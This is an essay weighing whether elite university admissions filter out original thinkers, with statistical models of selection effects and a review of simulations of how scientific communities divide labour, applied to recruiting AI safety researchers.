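# Elite admissions as a filter for conformity, and what that means for recruiting AI safety researchers

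## The claim that elite admissions select conformists

Elite selection is admission by a highly selective university, based on any mix of grades, tests, activities, essays and interviews. The best-known American examples, including Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Stanford, reject more than nine in ten applicants, and many employers in law, finance and consulting recruit mainly from those they admit. Critics have long said that these universities pick the wrong people. Some argue that they select for conformity, the habit of adjusting one's aims, views or choices to what peers or evaluators approve of, because the teenagers who win such a demanding contest are those best at giving evaluators what they want. William Deresiewicz, a literary critic who taught English at Yale for ten years, made this argument famous with his book *Excellent Sheep* (2014).

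The complaint matters to any field that recruits at such universities, including AI safety. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues aims its developers never intended. The field is young and recruits partly through student groups at places such as Harvard, MIT and Stanford. These groups teach introductory courses and point their members towards fellowships and jobs. Many people in the field also call it preparadigmatic, a term derived from Thomas Kuhn's account of science, meaning that its members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Such a field may depend heavily on originality, meaning ideas that depart from existing work and prove useful. If elite selection screens out the people who have such ideas, AI safety is recruiting in the wrong places.

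### What selective universities look at

American universities of this kind practise holistic review, in which admissions officers form one judgement from an applicant's school grades, scores on the SAT or ACT (the two national admissions tests), teachers' letters, activities outside class, essays and sometimes interview notes. Many also favour athletes and the children of alumni or large donors.

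In *Don't Send Your Kid to the Ivy League*, a 2014 New Republic article drawn from his book, Deresiewicz describes a day he spent on a Yale admissions committee in spring 2008, reading files from eastern Pennsylvania. Staff had already scored each applicant from one to four. Ones were admitted, and threes and fours had a chance only in special cases, such as a nationally ranked athlete or the child of a very rich donor, so the committee spent its day on the twos. It considered five or six activities too few. But it also usually rejected applicants who had only the numbers and the résumé ("no spark"), and it found one candidate with nine letters of recommendation and a huge number of activities "too intense".

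That scene only partly fits the complaint. The committee was clearly looking for something besides diligence, but it considered only people who had already met a standard for grades, scores and activities. Hardly anyone meets that standard without years of steady, supervised work.

Some parts of elite admissions have changed since 2008. David Brooks noted in *How the Ivy League Broke America* (The Atlantic, 2024) that many elite colleges dropped their test requirement, then brought it back because scores are a reliable sign of academic ability. Alonso (2026), in *Legacy Preferences Have Declined but Persist at Highly Selective Colleges*, reported that fewer colleges favour alumni's children than a decade ago, though some highly selective ones still do. The count came from Class Action, a group that campaigns against elitism in higher education.

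*How the College Essay Declared War on Critical Thinking* (2026), a college counsellor's opinion piece for the James G. Martin Center, an advocacy centre, says that Columbia's 1919 application asked about religious values. It says elite colleges then used the essay to judge "fit", which in practice meant keeping Jewish applicants out. If that is right, part of holistic review began as an open test of whether an applicant would fit in. This history does not show that admissions officers use essays that way now.

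All of this concerns American universities. China's gaokao and the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology give little or no weight to essays, club presidencies or charm. They select for performance in one kind of examination and the stamina to prepare for it. That may produce its own kind of conformity, but the case against résumé-building would need separate evidence to apply to Tsinghua or IIT Bombay.

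### What Deresiewicz saw at Yale and Columbia

Deresiewicz first made his case in *The Disadvantages of an Elite Education*, a 2008 essay in The American Scholar, after about two dozen years at Columbia and Yale as a student and teacher. He argues that to get into such a university, a teenager has to earn an A in every class, however dull the teacher or pointless the subject, and collect eight or ten activities, whatever else they might want to do. In his view, the people who manage this, whom he calls "world-class hoop-jumpers and teacher-pleasers", are the ones who have best learned to work within the system, and they will therefore struggle to see outside it or even to notice that it is there.

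Deresiewicz also argues that students who have only ever succeeded build their sense of themselves around success, so failure terrifies them and they avoid risks. Two graduate students, one from Yale and one from Harvard, told him that college friends who had tried to write poetry gave up within a year or two, while people they knew from less prestigious colleges were still writing. In the New Republic article, a student at Pomona says she would love to have time to think about what she is studying. When he asks whether she has considered not trying for an A in every class, she looks at him as if he had suggested something indecent.

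Deresiewicz writes that many of his students were bright, thoughtful and creative, but that most seemed content to "color within the lines". He was telling a seminar on the literature of friendship that an intellectual life needs introspection, and introspection needs solitude, when a student asked whether he meant that they were all "really excellent sheep". In the essay he answers, "Well, I don't know", which is more cautious than the book that took its title from the exchange.

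He thinks many independent minds end up at second-tier colleges. He says some students there are like those at Harvard but less gifted or driven, while others missed straight A's because they saved their effort for the classes that meant most to them, or perhaps because they sat in their rooms reading. By 2014 he was naming colleges (Reed, Kenyon, Wesleyan, Sewanee, Mount Holyoke) and writing that selection by grade average or number of activities "more often benefits the faithful drudge than the original mind".

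Deresiewicz's evidence is what he saw and what people told him. Reviewing the book in *White People Problems*, Greenberg (2014) complained that his research seemed to consist of conversations and email, and that most of the informants were former students or people he had met on his lecture tour. People who write to a well-known polemicist are not a random sample. Some of his observations would also have counted as evidence of conformity whatever the students did. When a friend at the University of Connecticut complained that his students did not think for themselves, Deresiewicz replied that Yale students did, but only because they knew their professors wanted it, which treats even independent thought as obedience. He also quotes a colleague who cannot imagine a Yale undergraduate today spending a weekend writing a breakthrough iPhone app, but the reviewer in *The New York Review of Books*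 pointed out that a gifted student at Harvard, Yale or Stanford is likely to be doing exactly that.

The one number he gives that bears on conformity is that, as of 2010, about a third of graduates at several top universities, including Harvard, Princeton and Cornell, went into finance or consulting. That is a striking share for two industries, but we can't tell from it whether the students already wanted those jobs when they arrived.

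### Restatements from 2024 to 2026

Brooks argues that Harvard, Yale and Princeton selected students by family background until the 1950s. James Conant, president of Harvard from 1933 to 1953, wanted to select for intelligence instead, which he believed school grades and tests revealed, and his view eventually won. Brooks thinks the resulting system overrates intelligence and mistakes success at school for success in life. He writes that grades show who is "persistent, self-disciplined, and compliant" but reveal little about creativity or courage. He adds that people who grow up in this system tend to become risk-averse because they fear that one failure will end their chances of success. Brooks cites far more research than Deresiewicz does, much of it on grades, test scores and later careers, but none for his claim about risk aversion.

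Brooks described his own experience in an interview for WNYC's *100 Years of 100 Things*. On the last day of a course at an elite university, he asked his students to name a book that had changed their lives. After a long silence, one explained that they did not read that way; they read only enough to get through class. Brooks concluded that such students are good at managing their time and become "players of the game". He also said that they know it is a game and are not fooled by the stories they tell in their application essays. Someone who knowingly conforms to win a prize may stop once the prize is won or the rules change.

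Students still make the charge against themselves. In The Stanford Review's *The Diversity Myth 30 Years Later*, a student writer complains that classmates of every background flock to consulting, big technology companies and the start-up programme Y Combinator, and that "we're still all sheep". The piece observes that applicants must use their essays to explain what makes them different and also persuade the committee that this kind of difference belongs at Stanford. So they learn to be different in a safe way, by picking an experience and drawing a lesson from it that the reader can comfortably applaud.

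In *The College Admissions Arms Race Might Be Good for America*, published in the same student paper, Cain (2026) draws a more cheerful conclusion from similar behaviour. Ambitious applicants, some as young as 14, now found companies and start projects simply to get into college. Cain concedes that much of this is performance but suggests it may still do some good. If he is right about the trend, part of what Deresiewicz described in 2008 is out of date. Applicants still do what they think committees want, but a teenager who has run a company, even half-sincerely, has practised something other than pleasing teachers.

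### Pinker's opposite complaint

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, answered Deresiewicz in The New Republic in 2014. Pinker wrote that he had spent his career among these students and did not recognise them in the portrait. He added that Deresiewicz had given no reason to think that today's Ivy League 18-year-olds are more callow or unsure of their lives than those of the past, or than 18-year-olds at other colleges. Deresiewicz did cite a survey on falling emotional well-being, but Pinker found that it showed students at private universities to be more sanguine about their emotional health than students at public ones. A Yale graduate from a labourer's family also objected to the portrait, in The New Republic's *I'm a Laborer's Son. I Went to Yale*. Conflicting personal accounts settle little, but Pinker's point about comparison is serious, because showing that elite students are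 unusually conformist requires comparing them with other students.

Pinker criticises admissions from the opposite direction. He says Harvard picks at most 10 percent of its students on academic merit, and the rest on a mixture that includes athletics, the arts, charity, donations and family ties. He presents the figure as common knowledge and gives no count, and it doesn't necessarily mean the other 90 percent are weak students. A few weeks into each term, he saw that half his students had stopped coming to lectures. Rowing, theatre and music took up their time, and these were the same sort of activities that had got them admitted. He proposes relying much more on standardised tests, perhaps by admitting the top scorers outright and filling the remaining places by lottery from qualified applicants.

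Pinker also finds it odd that the admissions officers whom Deresiewicz attacks defend holistic review by arguing that choosing by academic merit alone would fill the class with "zombies, sheep, and grinds". They share Deresiewicz's fear of admitting sheep, but their attempt to avoid such students produced the race for extracurricular activities that he blames for turning students into sheep. The two men partly agree about that race. Deresiewicz would cap the number of activities an applicant may list, while Pinker sees no reason to give rowing or the bassoon any weight at all.

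The remaining disagreement is about very able test-takers. Michael Roth, the president of Wesleyan, writes in *No Sheep Here at Wesleyan* that Pinker seems to think really smart people will think against the grain, because they follow an argument wherever it leads. Deresiewicz and Brooks think people can be smart without thinking independently. Studies of what grades and tests measure are directly relevant here. Deresiewicz's article dismisses the SAT, saying it measures parental income, while Pinker cites several studies in its defence. One of them followed teenagers chosen only for high SAT scores and found that they later won recognition for novels, plays and paintings, as well as in science and business.

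### Selection, shaping and incentives

If Deresiewicz is right about how elite students behave, their behavior could come from selection (universities chose them for it), shaping (college taught it to them), or incentives (their situation rewards it, so the same people would act differently elsewhere).

Deresiewicz switches between these explanations. He says that the students who get in are those who have best learned to work within the system (selection), that elite education "manufactures" timid young people (shaping), and that colleges make it easy to go to Wall Street (incentives). He also counts feeder schools, tutors and parents as part of elite education, so some of the shaping he describes happens before anyone applies. In an interview reported in Harvard Gazette's *Leaders or followers?*, he blamed the schools that set the criteria and upper-middle-class parents, and said the students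 were not really his targets.

Other writers take clearer positions. Roth was struck by the claim that students arrive with a wide variety of dreams and grow more alike by graduation, which would mean that college shapes them or that incentives affect them late. He also reports few sheep at Wesleyan, though as its president he may be biased. Nalwa, a high-school student in California, agrees in *The Sheep and the Fat Ox*, a 2015 reply in The Harvard Crimson, that elite graduates are sheep, but she argues that the colleges didn't make them so. She reasons that elite universities admit people who want to lead existing institutions, that these institutions welcome conformity and punish dissent, and that anyone who wants to lead one must first fit into it. On her account, colleges could not train students out of conformity, because the students have good reason to conform.

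The best way to recruit depends on why students conform. If admissions offices select conformists, original people are scarce among the students from the first week, and persuasion won't change that. If university makes students conform after they arrive, it helps to reach them early. And if students conform because consulting firms offer money, status and a clear next step, recruiters who can offer a research salary and a respected place to work might find that many of them have more independent ideas than their career choices suggest.

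### Five claims in one argument

The case against recruiting AI safety researchers from elite universities conflates several claims that can be tested with different kinds of evidence. Here, "the elite pool" means people who passed elite selection and whom a recruiter can reach at those universities.

1. The filter rewards diligence, credential-seeking and caution.
2. These qualities trade off against originality.
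3. The elite pool is therefore short of original people.
4. A preparadigmatic field needs original people more than it needs able executors.
5. A recruiter can find them better elsewhere.

Deresiewicz and Brooks focus mostly on what the filter rewards. Psychologists would look first at conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organised, persistent and rule-abiding, and high grades seem to require a lot of it. But a conscientious student need not be a conformist, since someone can work persistently for years on a problem that every adviser thinks hopeless.

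The case depends on a trade-off between persistence and originality, but its proponents offer much less argument for this. Originality is more closely related to openness, the trait of curiosity, imagination and interest in new ideas, and by definition a person can be both open and persistent. Education Week (2014) reported two analyses of undergraduates in which grit and perseverance did not predict creative achievement, either artistic or scientific. These results are evidence against the idea that hard work alone makes people creative, but they don't show a trade-off, which would require the persistent students to do worse.

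Even if there is a trade-off, "short of original people" could mean that they make up a smaller share of the elite pool than of other pools, or that the elite pool has few of them in total. A recruiter may care more about the total. The claim about what a preparadigmatic field needs comes from a different debate, among people in AI safety, about how sciences develop.

Deresiewicz's advice to look to second-tier colleges instead rests on a plausible story about students who neglected the classes that bored them, but he doesn't try to count these students. They are also hard to recognise. Chester Finn, an education-policy scholar, raised this problem in Education Next's *David Brooks vs. Meritocracy*, in response to Brooks's proposal to redefine merit around curiosity, a sense of mission, social intelligence and agility. Finn argued that these qualities are exceptionally hard to measure, that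 judging them is slow, expensive and open to manipulation, and that test scores, for all their faults, come closer to objectivity. A recruiter who stops using the university's name as a signal faces the same difficulty, with many more candidates to assess.

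## What selecting on grades and tests does to a trait nobody measures

Admissions officers do not score applicants for originality, but selection can still make the trait more or less common among the students they admit if originality correlates with what they do score. A small statistical model shows how large that effect could be, and so whether the elite pool is likely to be short of original people. The model's correlations are illustrations, not estimates.

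### Admitting the top 1 percent

Suppose a whole age group applies, and the officers' judgement of each applicant is summarised by one number, the admissions score Z. Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the universities admit the top 1 percent, everyone above 2.33. For this distribution, the average score of those above a cut-off is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people above it. The average admitted student therefore has a score of about 0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67.

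Originality, O, has the same distribution and correlates with Z at r. That makes it the sum of a part that moves with Z and a part, e, that has nothing to do with admission:

$$O = rZ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$$

Among admitted students e still averages zero, so their mean originality is r times 2.67. The spread of O hardly changes (its variance becomes 1 − 0.90r²). We can use the mean and the spread to calculate how many admitted students exceed any given level of originality.

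This section counts people as highly original if they are more than two standard deviations above the population mean, as 2.3 percent of people are. If r is −0.1, admitted students average 0.27 standard deviations below the mean and 1.1 percent of them are highly original, about half the population share. If r is +0.2, they average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean and 6.8 percent are highly original, about three times the population share.

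These correlations are weak. At −0.1, the admissions score accounts for 1 percent of the variation in originality, too little for any teacher to notice. But the sign of r alone determines whether original people are underrepresented in the elite pool. That sign is hard to establish, because a study needs almost 800 applicants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.1, even with a good measure of originality.

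### Rate and count

A research field presumably wants people who are both able and original. Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.7 with the admissions score and none with originality, while r, the correlation between originality and the score, stays at the critics' value of −0.1. People more than 2 standard deviations above the mean on both traits average 2.37 on each, so their average admissions score is 0.7 × 2.37 − 0.1 × 2.37, or 1.42. Admission requires 2.33. About 11 percent of them get in, compared with 1 percent of everybody.

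In an age group of a million, the numbers come out like this:

| Place in the admissions ranking | People | Above +2 on both traits | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 59 | 1 in 170 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 238 | 1 in 380 |
| Remaining 90% | 900,000 | 221 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 518 | 1 in 1,930 |

So even when admissions select slightly against originality, people with both traits are about eleven times as common in the elite pool as in the population, because the filter selects so strongly for ability. The correlation between Z and O would have to fall to nearly −0.4 before that advantage disappeared. But 459 of the 518 people with both traits, nearly nine in ten, are outside the elite pool.

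A recruiter who pays for each person reached, by running an introductory course or reading applications, should care about the share of students with both traits. For that recruiter the elite pool is the best of the three, unless reaching a student there costs more than about twice as much as reaching one in the next tier. A recruiter who wants as many people with both traits as possible should look to the next tier, which has four times as many of them. Deresiewicz's advice to look at second-tier colleges therefore makes sense for that recruiter, even if he is wrong about admissions. Even with r at +0.2, the elite pool would hold only 39 percent of the people with both traits.

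The bottom tier of the ranking has nearly as many of these people as the next tier up, but they are spread among ten times as many others, so nobody could find them by visiting campuses. A recruiter would need to give them a way to come forward, such as an open competition or a public problem set.

### If the traits are linked, or the tails are fat

Assuming that ability and originality are unrelated favours the critics. If they instead correlate at 0.3, and officers reward ability while ignoring originality, then originality correlates with the admissions score at 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, because able people are more often original. The share of highly original students triples, and 4.3 percent of the elite pool is above +2 on both traits, against 0.6 percent before. To bring the correlation between originality and the admissions score down to −0.1, officers would have to select against originality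 quite strongly. Among applicants of equal ability, that correlation would have to be about −0.46. This is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than "admissions slightly favour the dutiful".

These results also depend on the normal curve, whose tails thin out so quickly that a small shift in the average has larger effects further out. If the cutoff for originality is +3 instead of +2, an r of −0.1 cuts the share of original people to 38 percent of its normal level, and an r of +0.2 multiplies it by 4.4. If the upper tail were fatter, with the number of people above a given level falling only with the cube of that level, the shift from an r of −0.1 would remove 31 percent of the people above +2 and 23 percent of those above +3. The sign of r would still matter, but less for the most exceptional people, who are arguably the ones a young field most wants.

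A single correlation can also hide a relationship that changes at the extremes. *The association between personality and cognitive ability* (Rammstedt, Danner and Martin, 2016) compared personality with literacy and numeracy scores in a broad sample of German adults and found that very high conscientiousness in particular went with lower scores. If diligence and originality were related in this way, a study of ordinary students might find no conflict between them, even though a filter that demands extreme diligence would select against originality.

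### Why studies of admitted students find so little

Comparing the admissions ratings and originality of students at an elite university is a nearly useless way to estimate r because of range restriction, the distortion of a correlation when a study covers only people who passed a cut-off. Among the top 1 percent, admissions scores have a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 1, so they vary too little to show much effect. A correlation of +0.2 among applicants, which would mean that the filter triples the share of highly original people, shrinks to about +0.06 among students. A correlation of −0.1, which would mean that the filter halves that share, shrinks to −0.03. In a survey of a few hundred undergraduates, both would look like zero.

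Research on expertise has the same problem. *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article in the Journal of Expertise, describes how the lack of a strong link between cognitive ability and skill led some researchers to conclude that ability plays no role in becoming an expert.

 Those researchers had looked only at people who were already good.

Statisticians can partly correct this distortion. The psychologist Robert Thorndike devised formulas that estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted, given how much the admissions scores vary in each group. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, tested these formulas and two newer methods on simulated data, where they knew the true correlation. In one run, an entrance test correlated with later success at 0.57 among 1,000 applicants but at only 0.37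 among the fifth who got in. On average, the better methods came close to the true figure. When only one applicant in ten got in, though, a typical estimate was still off by about 0.1. That error is as large as the negative correlation the critics' argument requires, so data on rejected applicants would be far more useful than a correction.

### The trade-off that admission creates

Selection can also produce a correlation that did not exist before, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) illustrates it with basketball. Height obviously helps, yet among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, who ranged from 5'9" to 7'3", it had no significant correlation with either points scored or overall contribution to winning. A short player reaches the NBA only if he is superb at everything else, while a very tall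 one can get in with less skill.

The same thing happens whenever one strength can make up for another in an application. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated applicants whose test scores and school grades were uncorrelated, then admitted the top fifth on the sum of the two. Among those admitted, the correlation was −0.71. With an unlimited number of applicants, it would be −0.64. Huber and colleagues used four noisier measures and admitted the top tenth, which produced a weaker correlation of −0.25 between test scores and the rest of the application. In their simulations, a test that predicts nothing among applicants appears to predict failure among students even if the university rejects only one applicant in twenty.

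Selection can make two unrelated traits look opposed to a professor who meets only admitted students. Suppose diligence correlates with the admissions score at 0.5 and brilliance at 0.7, and the two are unrelated among applicants. With a top 1 percent cut-off, selection changes their covariance from zero to −0.90 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about −0.32. Dividing by the product of their standard deviations among admitted students gives a correlation of −0.48. The professor would correctly see that harder-working students tend to be less brilliant, but would be wrong to conclude that diligence drives out brilliance, because selection created the correlation.

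Selection could produce Deresiewicz's contrast between faithful drudges and original minds in his seminars even if diligence and originality were unrelated among 17-year-olds in general. But it creates a negative link between the two only if admissions officers reward both. If they reward diligence and penalise originality, selection pushes the link in the positive direction, because an original applicant then has to be exceptionally diligent to get in. So a trade-off in the classroom means either that the trade-off also exists among applicants or that officers favour originality, and it can't show by itself that admissions screen out original people.

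His account of second-tier colleges has the same weakness. A college whose students come from a narrow band of the ranking, strong enough to get in but not strong enough for Yale, will have gifted students with patchy grades alongside diligent ones with less talent, which is roughly what he describes. This doesn't affect his separate claim that most Yale students were cautious, because that claim is about how common one trait is.

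Psychologists have had a similar argument about conscientiousness and intelligence. Several studies found that more intelligent people were slightly less conscientious, and some researchers explained this by saying that less able people work harder to compensate. Murray, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *How are conscientiousness and cognitive ability related to one another?*, suggested that the correlation instead came from the samples, most of which were drawn from universities, where people low on both traits are missing. Rammstedt and colleagues still found correlations of −0.09 and −0.08 in a German sample drawn from population registers. Selection into college therefore can't be the whole explanation, though only 3,758 of the original 5,465 participants took part in the follow-up that measured personality. *Predicting School Grades*, a study of whether conscientiousness can make up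 for lower intelligence, cites a recent meta-analysis that found no overall correlation. Any correlation is far too small to support the idea that bright people and diligent people are separate groups.

A more recent dispute concerns early achievement, which is what elite admissions mostly reward. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, Science, 2025) reported that among top adult performers, the very best had tended to do less well early on. Michel Nivard, whose reply appears in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), objected that early and adult performance can be positively related in the population and still show a negative link when a study includes only the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, found the same pattern in simulations and in records from chess and athletics.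 A negative link among top performers is therefore poor evidence for recruiting people with weaker early records, although this doesn't prove that early success helps the very best.

A partial remedy is to compare schools that select differently. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) points out that an association created by one school's admissions rule may vanish under another rule, whereas a real one should persist. The trade-off between diligence and originality would be much more believable if diligent students seemed less original at all three of Yale, a university that admits by examination alone, and one that takes nearly everyone.

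### The second filter

AI safety groups at Harvard or Stanford recruit from the students who come to an introductory course on an unusual subject, so their recruits are not a random sample of the student body. These students may differ from their classmates more than their classmates differ from everyone else.

With r at −0.1, about 114 of the 10,000 admitted students are highly original. If the 2 percent most interested in the field volunteer, and interest correlates with originality at 0.3 but is unrelated to the admissions score, volunteering raises average originality by 0.73, far more than admission lowered it. About 5.3 percent of the 200 volunteers are highly original, more than twice the share in the population. The share would be even higher, 9.2 percent, among volunteers selected the same way from the whole population, but they would lack the elite pool's advantage in ability. Only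 about 11 of the 114 highly original admitted students volunteer, however.

Self-selection may also work against originality if the field becomes a respectable line on a CV and starts to attract students who want the next credential. If interest correlated with originality at −0.1 instead, the share among volunteers would fall to 0.6 percent, or about one person in the 200. Recruiters can't change what Harvard's admissions office rewards, but they have some control over who volunteers, because how a group advertises itself and what it asks of newcomers affect who turns up.

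The people who run fellowships then face Berkson's paradox too. If they accept some applicants mainly for an impressive degree and others mainly for a striking research idea, the fellows from elite universities will seem less original than the rest, even if applicants from elite universities and other applicants were equally original.

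## Whether a field without a paradigm needs unconventional researchers

Even if original people are scarce at elite universities, that is a problem for AI safety only if the field needs a lot of them. People who think it does often appeal to Kuhn, though his writing supports only part of their argument. They say that an established science can use anyone who is good at solving well-defined problems, whereas a field without a paradigm needs people who can work out what the problems are.

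### Kuhn on tradition and originality

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes what a science looks like before it has a paradigm, by which he mainly means an achievement that wins over the rival schools and leaves plenty of problems for others to solve. In the early eighteenth century, for example, there were nearly as many theories of electricity as leading experimenters. Nobody could take shared beliefs for granted, so each writer started again from the foundations. Benjamin Franklin's theory ended much of this disagreement, partly because it could explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

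The early electricians had plenty of new ideas but no result that rival schools had to take seriously. On this reading, a preparadigmatic field may need fewer new frameworks and more people willing to work on one framework until it solves a problem that researchers in rival schools also care about, which probably takes stamina as well as imagination. Kuhn also observed that the people who invent a new paradigm are almost always very young or new to the field. That favours outsiders, but a newcomer need not have an unconventional mind, and a Harvard sophomore is as new to AI safety as anyone.

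Kuhn addressed talent more directly in "The Essential Tension", a talk he gave in 1959 at a conference on identifying promising scientists. A popular view there was that a good scientist is a divergent thinker, free of prejudice and happy to play with unlikely ideas. He agreed that science needs such thinking, but thought his audience was neglecting convergent thinking, the ability to work within an agreed tradition. Science students learn from textbooks and practise standard solutions to standard problems, with little encouragement to consider alternatives, yet this rigid education produces a steady supply of innovations. His explanation was that only someone who knows a tradition thoroughly will push it far enough to find where it fails, and will recognise the failure. A successful scientist therefore often has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. In a footnote he added that,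 strictly speaking, the professional group must have both qualities, and individual members may lean either way.

So Kuhn supports neither side. If he is right, years of obedient study don't disqualify anyone from original work, and may even be necessary for it. But his argument is about fields with a tradition to learn, which a preparadigmatic field by definition lacks. A degree in physics or computer science teaches a recruit the tradition of a neighbouring field, but how much of that carries over is an open question.

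### Followers and mavericks

Kuhn's footnote raises the possibility that a field needs a mixture of people. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates a community of scientists to try to find out which mixture works best. It represents a research topic as a 101-by-101 grid whose edges wrap round. Each square is one approach to the topic, a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. The square's height is the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is a flat plain of worthless approaches, with two hills rising from it.

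The simulated scientists start at random places on the plain. They can't see the hills from a distance, but they can tell which of the eight neighbouring squares somebody has already tried, much as real scientists can read each other's publications. Followers and mavericks use this information in opposite ways:

- A follower looks for a neighbouring square that somebody has tried and that is more significant than the present one, and moves there. If the tried squares are no better, the follower moves to an untried one, or stops if there is none. If nobody has tried any of the neighbours, the follower picks one at random.
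- A maverick whose last step did not lead downhill moves to an untried neighbouring square. If there is none, the maverick moves to a higher square or stops. After a downhill step, the maverick goes back and sets off in a new random direction.

A third type, the controls, ignore everybody else and climb by trial and error.

Mavericks did far better than followers. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 percent of runs, taking 80 turns on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in 12 percent of runs. A community of 400 mavericks explored 90 percent of the significant squares within 200 turns, while 400 followers explored 17 percent in 1,000 turns. Adding ten mavericks to those 400 followers raised the figure to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks produced part of this gain by leading followers to better ground.

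They concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks, but in their simulation a community made up entirely of mavericks did best. They justified the mixed team by assuming that mavericks cost more, because a follower can borrow techniques and equipment from colleagues. That is plausible, but they did not include costs in the simulation, so we can't use it to work out the right proportion.

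### The errors in the simulation

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports that two of the three types in the original code did not behave as Weisberg and Muldoon had described. Followers were supposed to move to a tried square only if it was more significant than their own, but in the code they also moved if it was equally significant. Every square on the plain is equally worthless, so a lone follower took one step and then kept returning to the square it had just left for the rest of the run. A different fault made the controls stand still 98 percent of the time on the plain.

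Correcting these errors removed most of the difference between followers and mavericks in finding the summits. Groups of ten followers found both summits in 79 percent of runs and groups of ten mavericks in 75 percent, in almost the same time. Groups of ten controls, who ignored everyone else, always found both. Mavericks still explored more than followers. In communities of 200, mavericks covered 51 percent of the significant squares in 200 turns and followers covered 29 percent, but controls covered 84 percent.

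The case for a mixed team was weaker. When Alexander and colleagues counted separately what each type had explored, mavericks did not help followers explore more. On their own, 100 followers covered 23 percent of the significant squares, compared with 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them. The followers also seemed to hinder the mavericks, since 50 mavericks covered 19 percent alongside 100 followers but only 12 percent alongside 400.

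They also tried a "swarm", in which everyone follows the same rule and steers according to where nearby colleagues are. In one version, members steer away from each other. With 100 scientists, this swarm found both summits within 37 turns in half the runs, compared with 54 for mavericks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because swarm members had a small chance each turn of guessing the way to the nearest summit and mavericks did not. Still, a community can evidently spread out over many approaches without containing different kinds of people.

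Alexander and colleagues object more broadly that all such results depend on the shape of the landscape. They built more complicated landscapes, in which the value of one scientific belief depends on which other beliefs a scientist holds. When similar sets of beliefs had similar value, copying a colleague's successful change made scientists much faster, in one setting cutting the time from about 994 steps to 508. When the values were unrelated, copying made almost no difference to how well scientists did. Nobody knows which case AI safety resembles. They also pointed out that scientists sometimes misjudge an approach and publish the wrong verdict. Mavericks, who avoid approaches others have tried, might then overlook a good idea for a very long time. That seems a real danger in a young field where a few discouraging experiments can discredit an idea.

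*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2018) reproduced the 2009 results in another programming language, but it too found that small changes to the model's rules matter. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) attributed the apparent superiority of mavericks to implausible modelling choices. Thoma built an alternative model with "explorers", who seek novel approaches, and "extractors", who develop what others have found. In her model a mixed community does best, provided scientists can move to new topics fairly freely and know something about work unlike their own. The more flexible and informed they are, the more a mixture helps. This suggests that a field's progress depends partly on how it trains researchers and lets them change direction, whoever it recruits.

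### Disagreement, diversity and ability

A research community can also abandon a good idea because everyone sees the same misleading results. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, modeled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is slightly better. In each round they use the method that looks better to them, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their beliefs. If everyone sees everyone's results, a few unlucky trials can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody uses it again to discover the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learn more slowly but are right more often, because someone usually keeps trying the unpopular method. Strong initial opinions have a similar effect, but when Zollman combined them with fewer connections,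 disagreement lasted too long and the community failed to settle on a method.

His historical example is the stomach ulcer. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about three decades later. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that fewer connections between researchers help only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods differ little in how well they work, data are scarce or the community is small. Parts of AI safety may well be hard in this sense.

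The scientists in Zollman's model all reason in the same way, so the useful disagreement comes from who talks to whom and what they believed at the start. This suggests that recruits from a handful of campuses could abandon a good idea together if they all read the same introductory material and follow each other's work, even if every one of them is independent-minded. A funder could reduce that risk by supporting groups with different starting points, some of which could be at elite universities.

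In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated solvers that search a ring of random numbers for high values. Each solver has its own list of step sizes to try, and its ability is the average value it reaches alone. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than groups of the ten best, because the best tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

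Hong and Page also proved that, with a large enough pool of solvers, a sufficiently big random group will almost certainly beat an equal number of the individually best. The theorem assumes that every solver is competent and that whenever one is stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can improve on it. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem has very little content. She argued that in a very large pool the "best" solvers are copies of one another, so they all get stuck together, while the assumptions practically guarantee that the random group succeeds. In her view, the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which are well known in computing, and should not be read as a finding about human diversity. In later simulations by Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), groups of the best solvers did better on smoother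 problems, where skill at one problem carries over to similar ones.

| Model | Ability | Team it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and Muldoon | Everyone is equally talented and always learns the true worth of an approach by trying it | Mavericks, or a mixed team if mavericks cost more |
| Alexander and colleagues | The same, except that swarm members sometimes guess the way uphill | Depends on the landscape; people who all use one rule can do very well |
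| Thoma | No differences in talent; flexibility and knowledge of others' work vary | Mixed, if people are flexible and informed |
| Zollman | Everyone reasons equally well | People who disagree for a while, with no need for mavericks |
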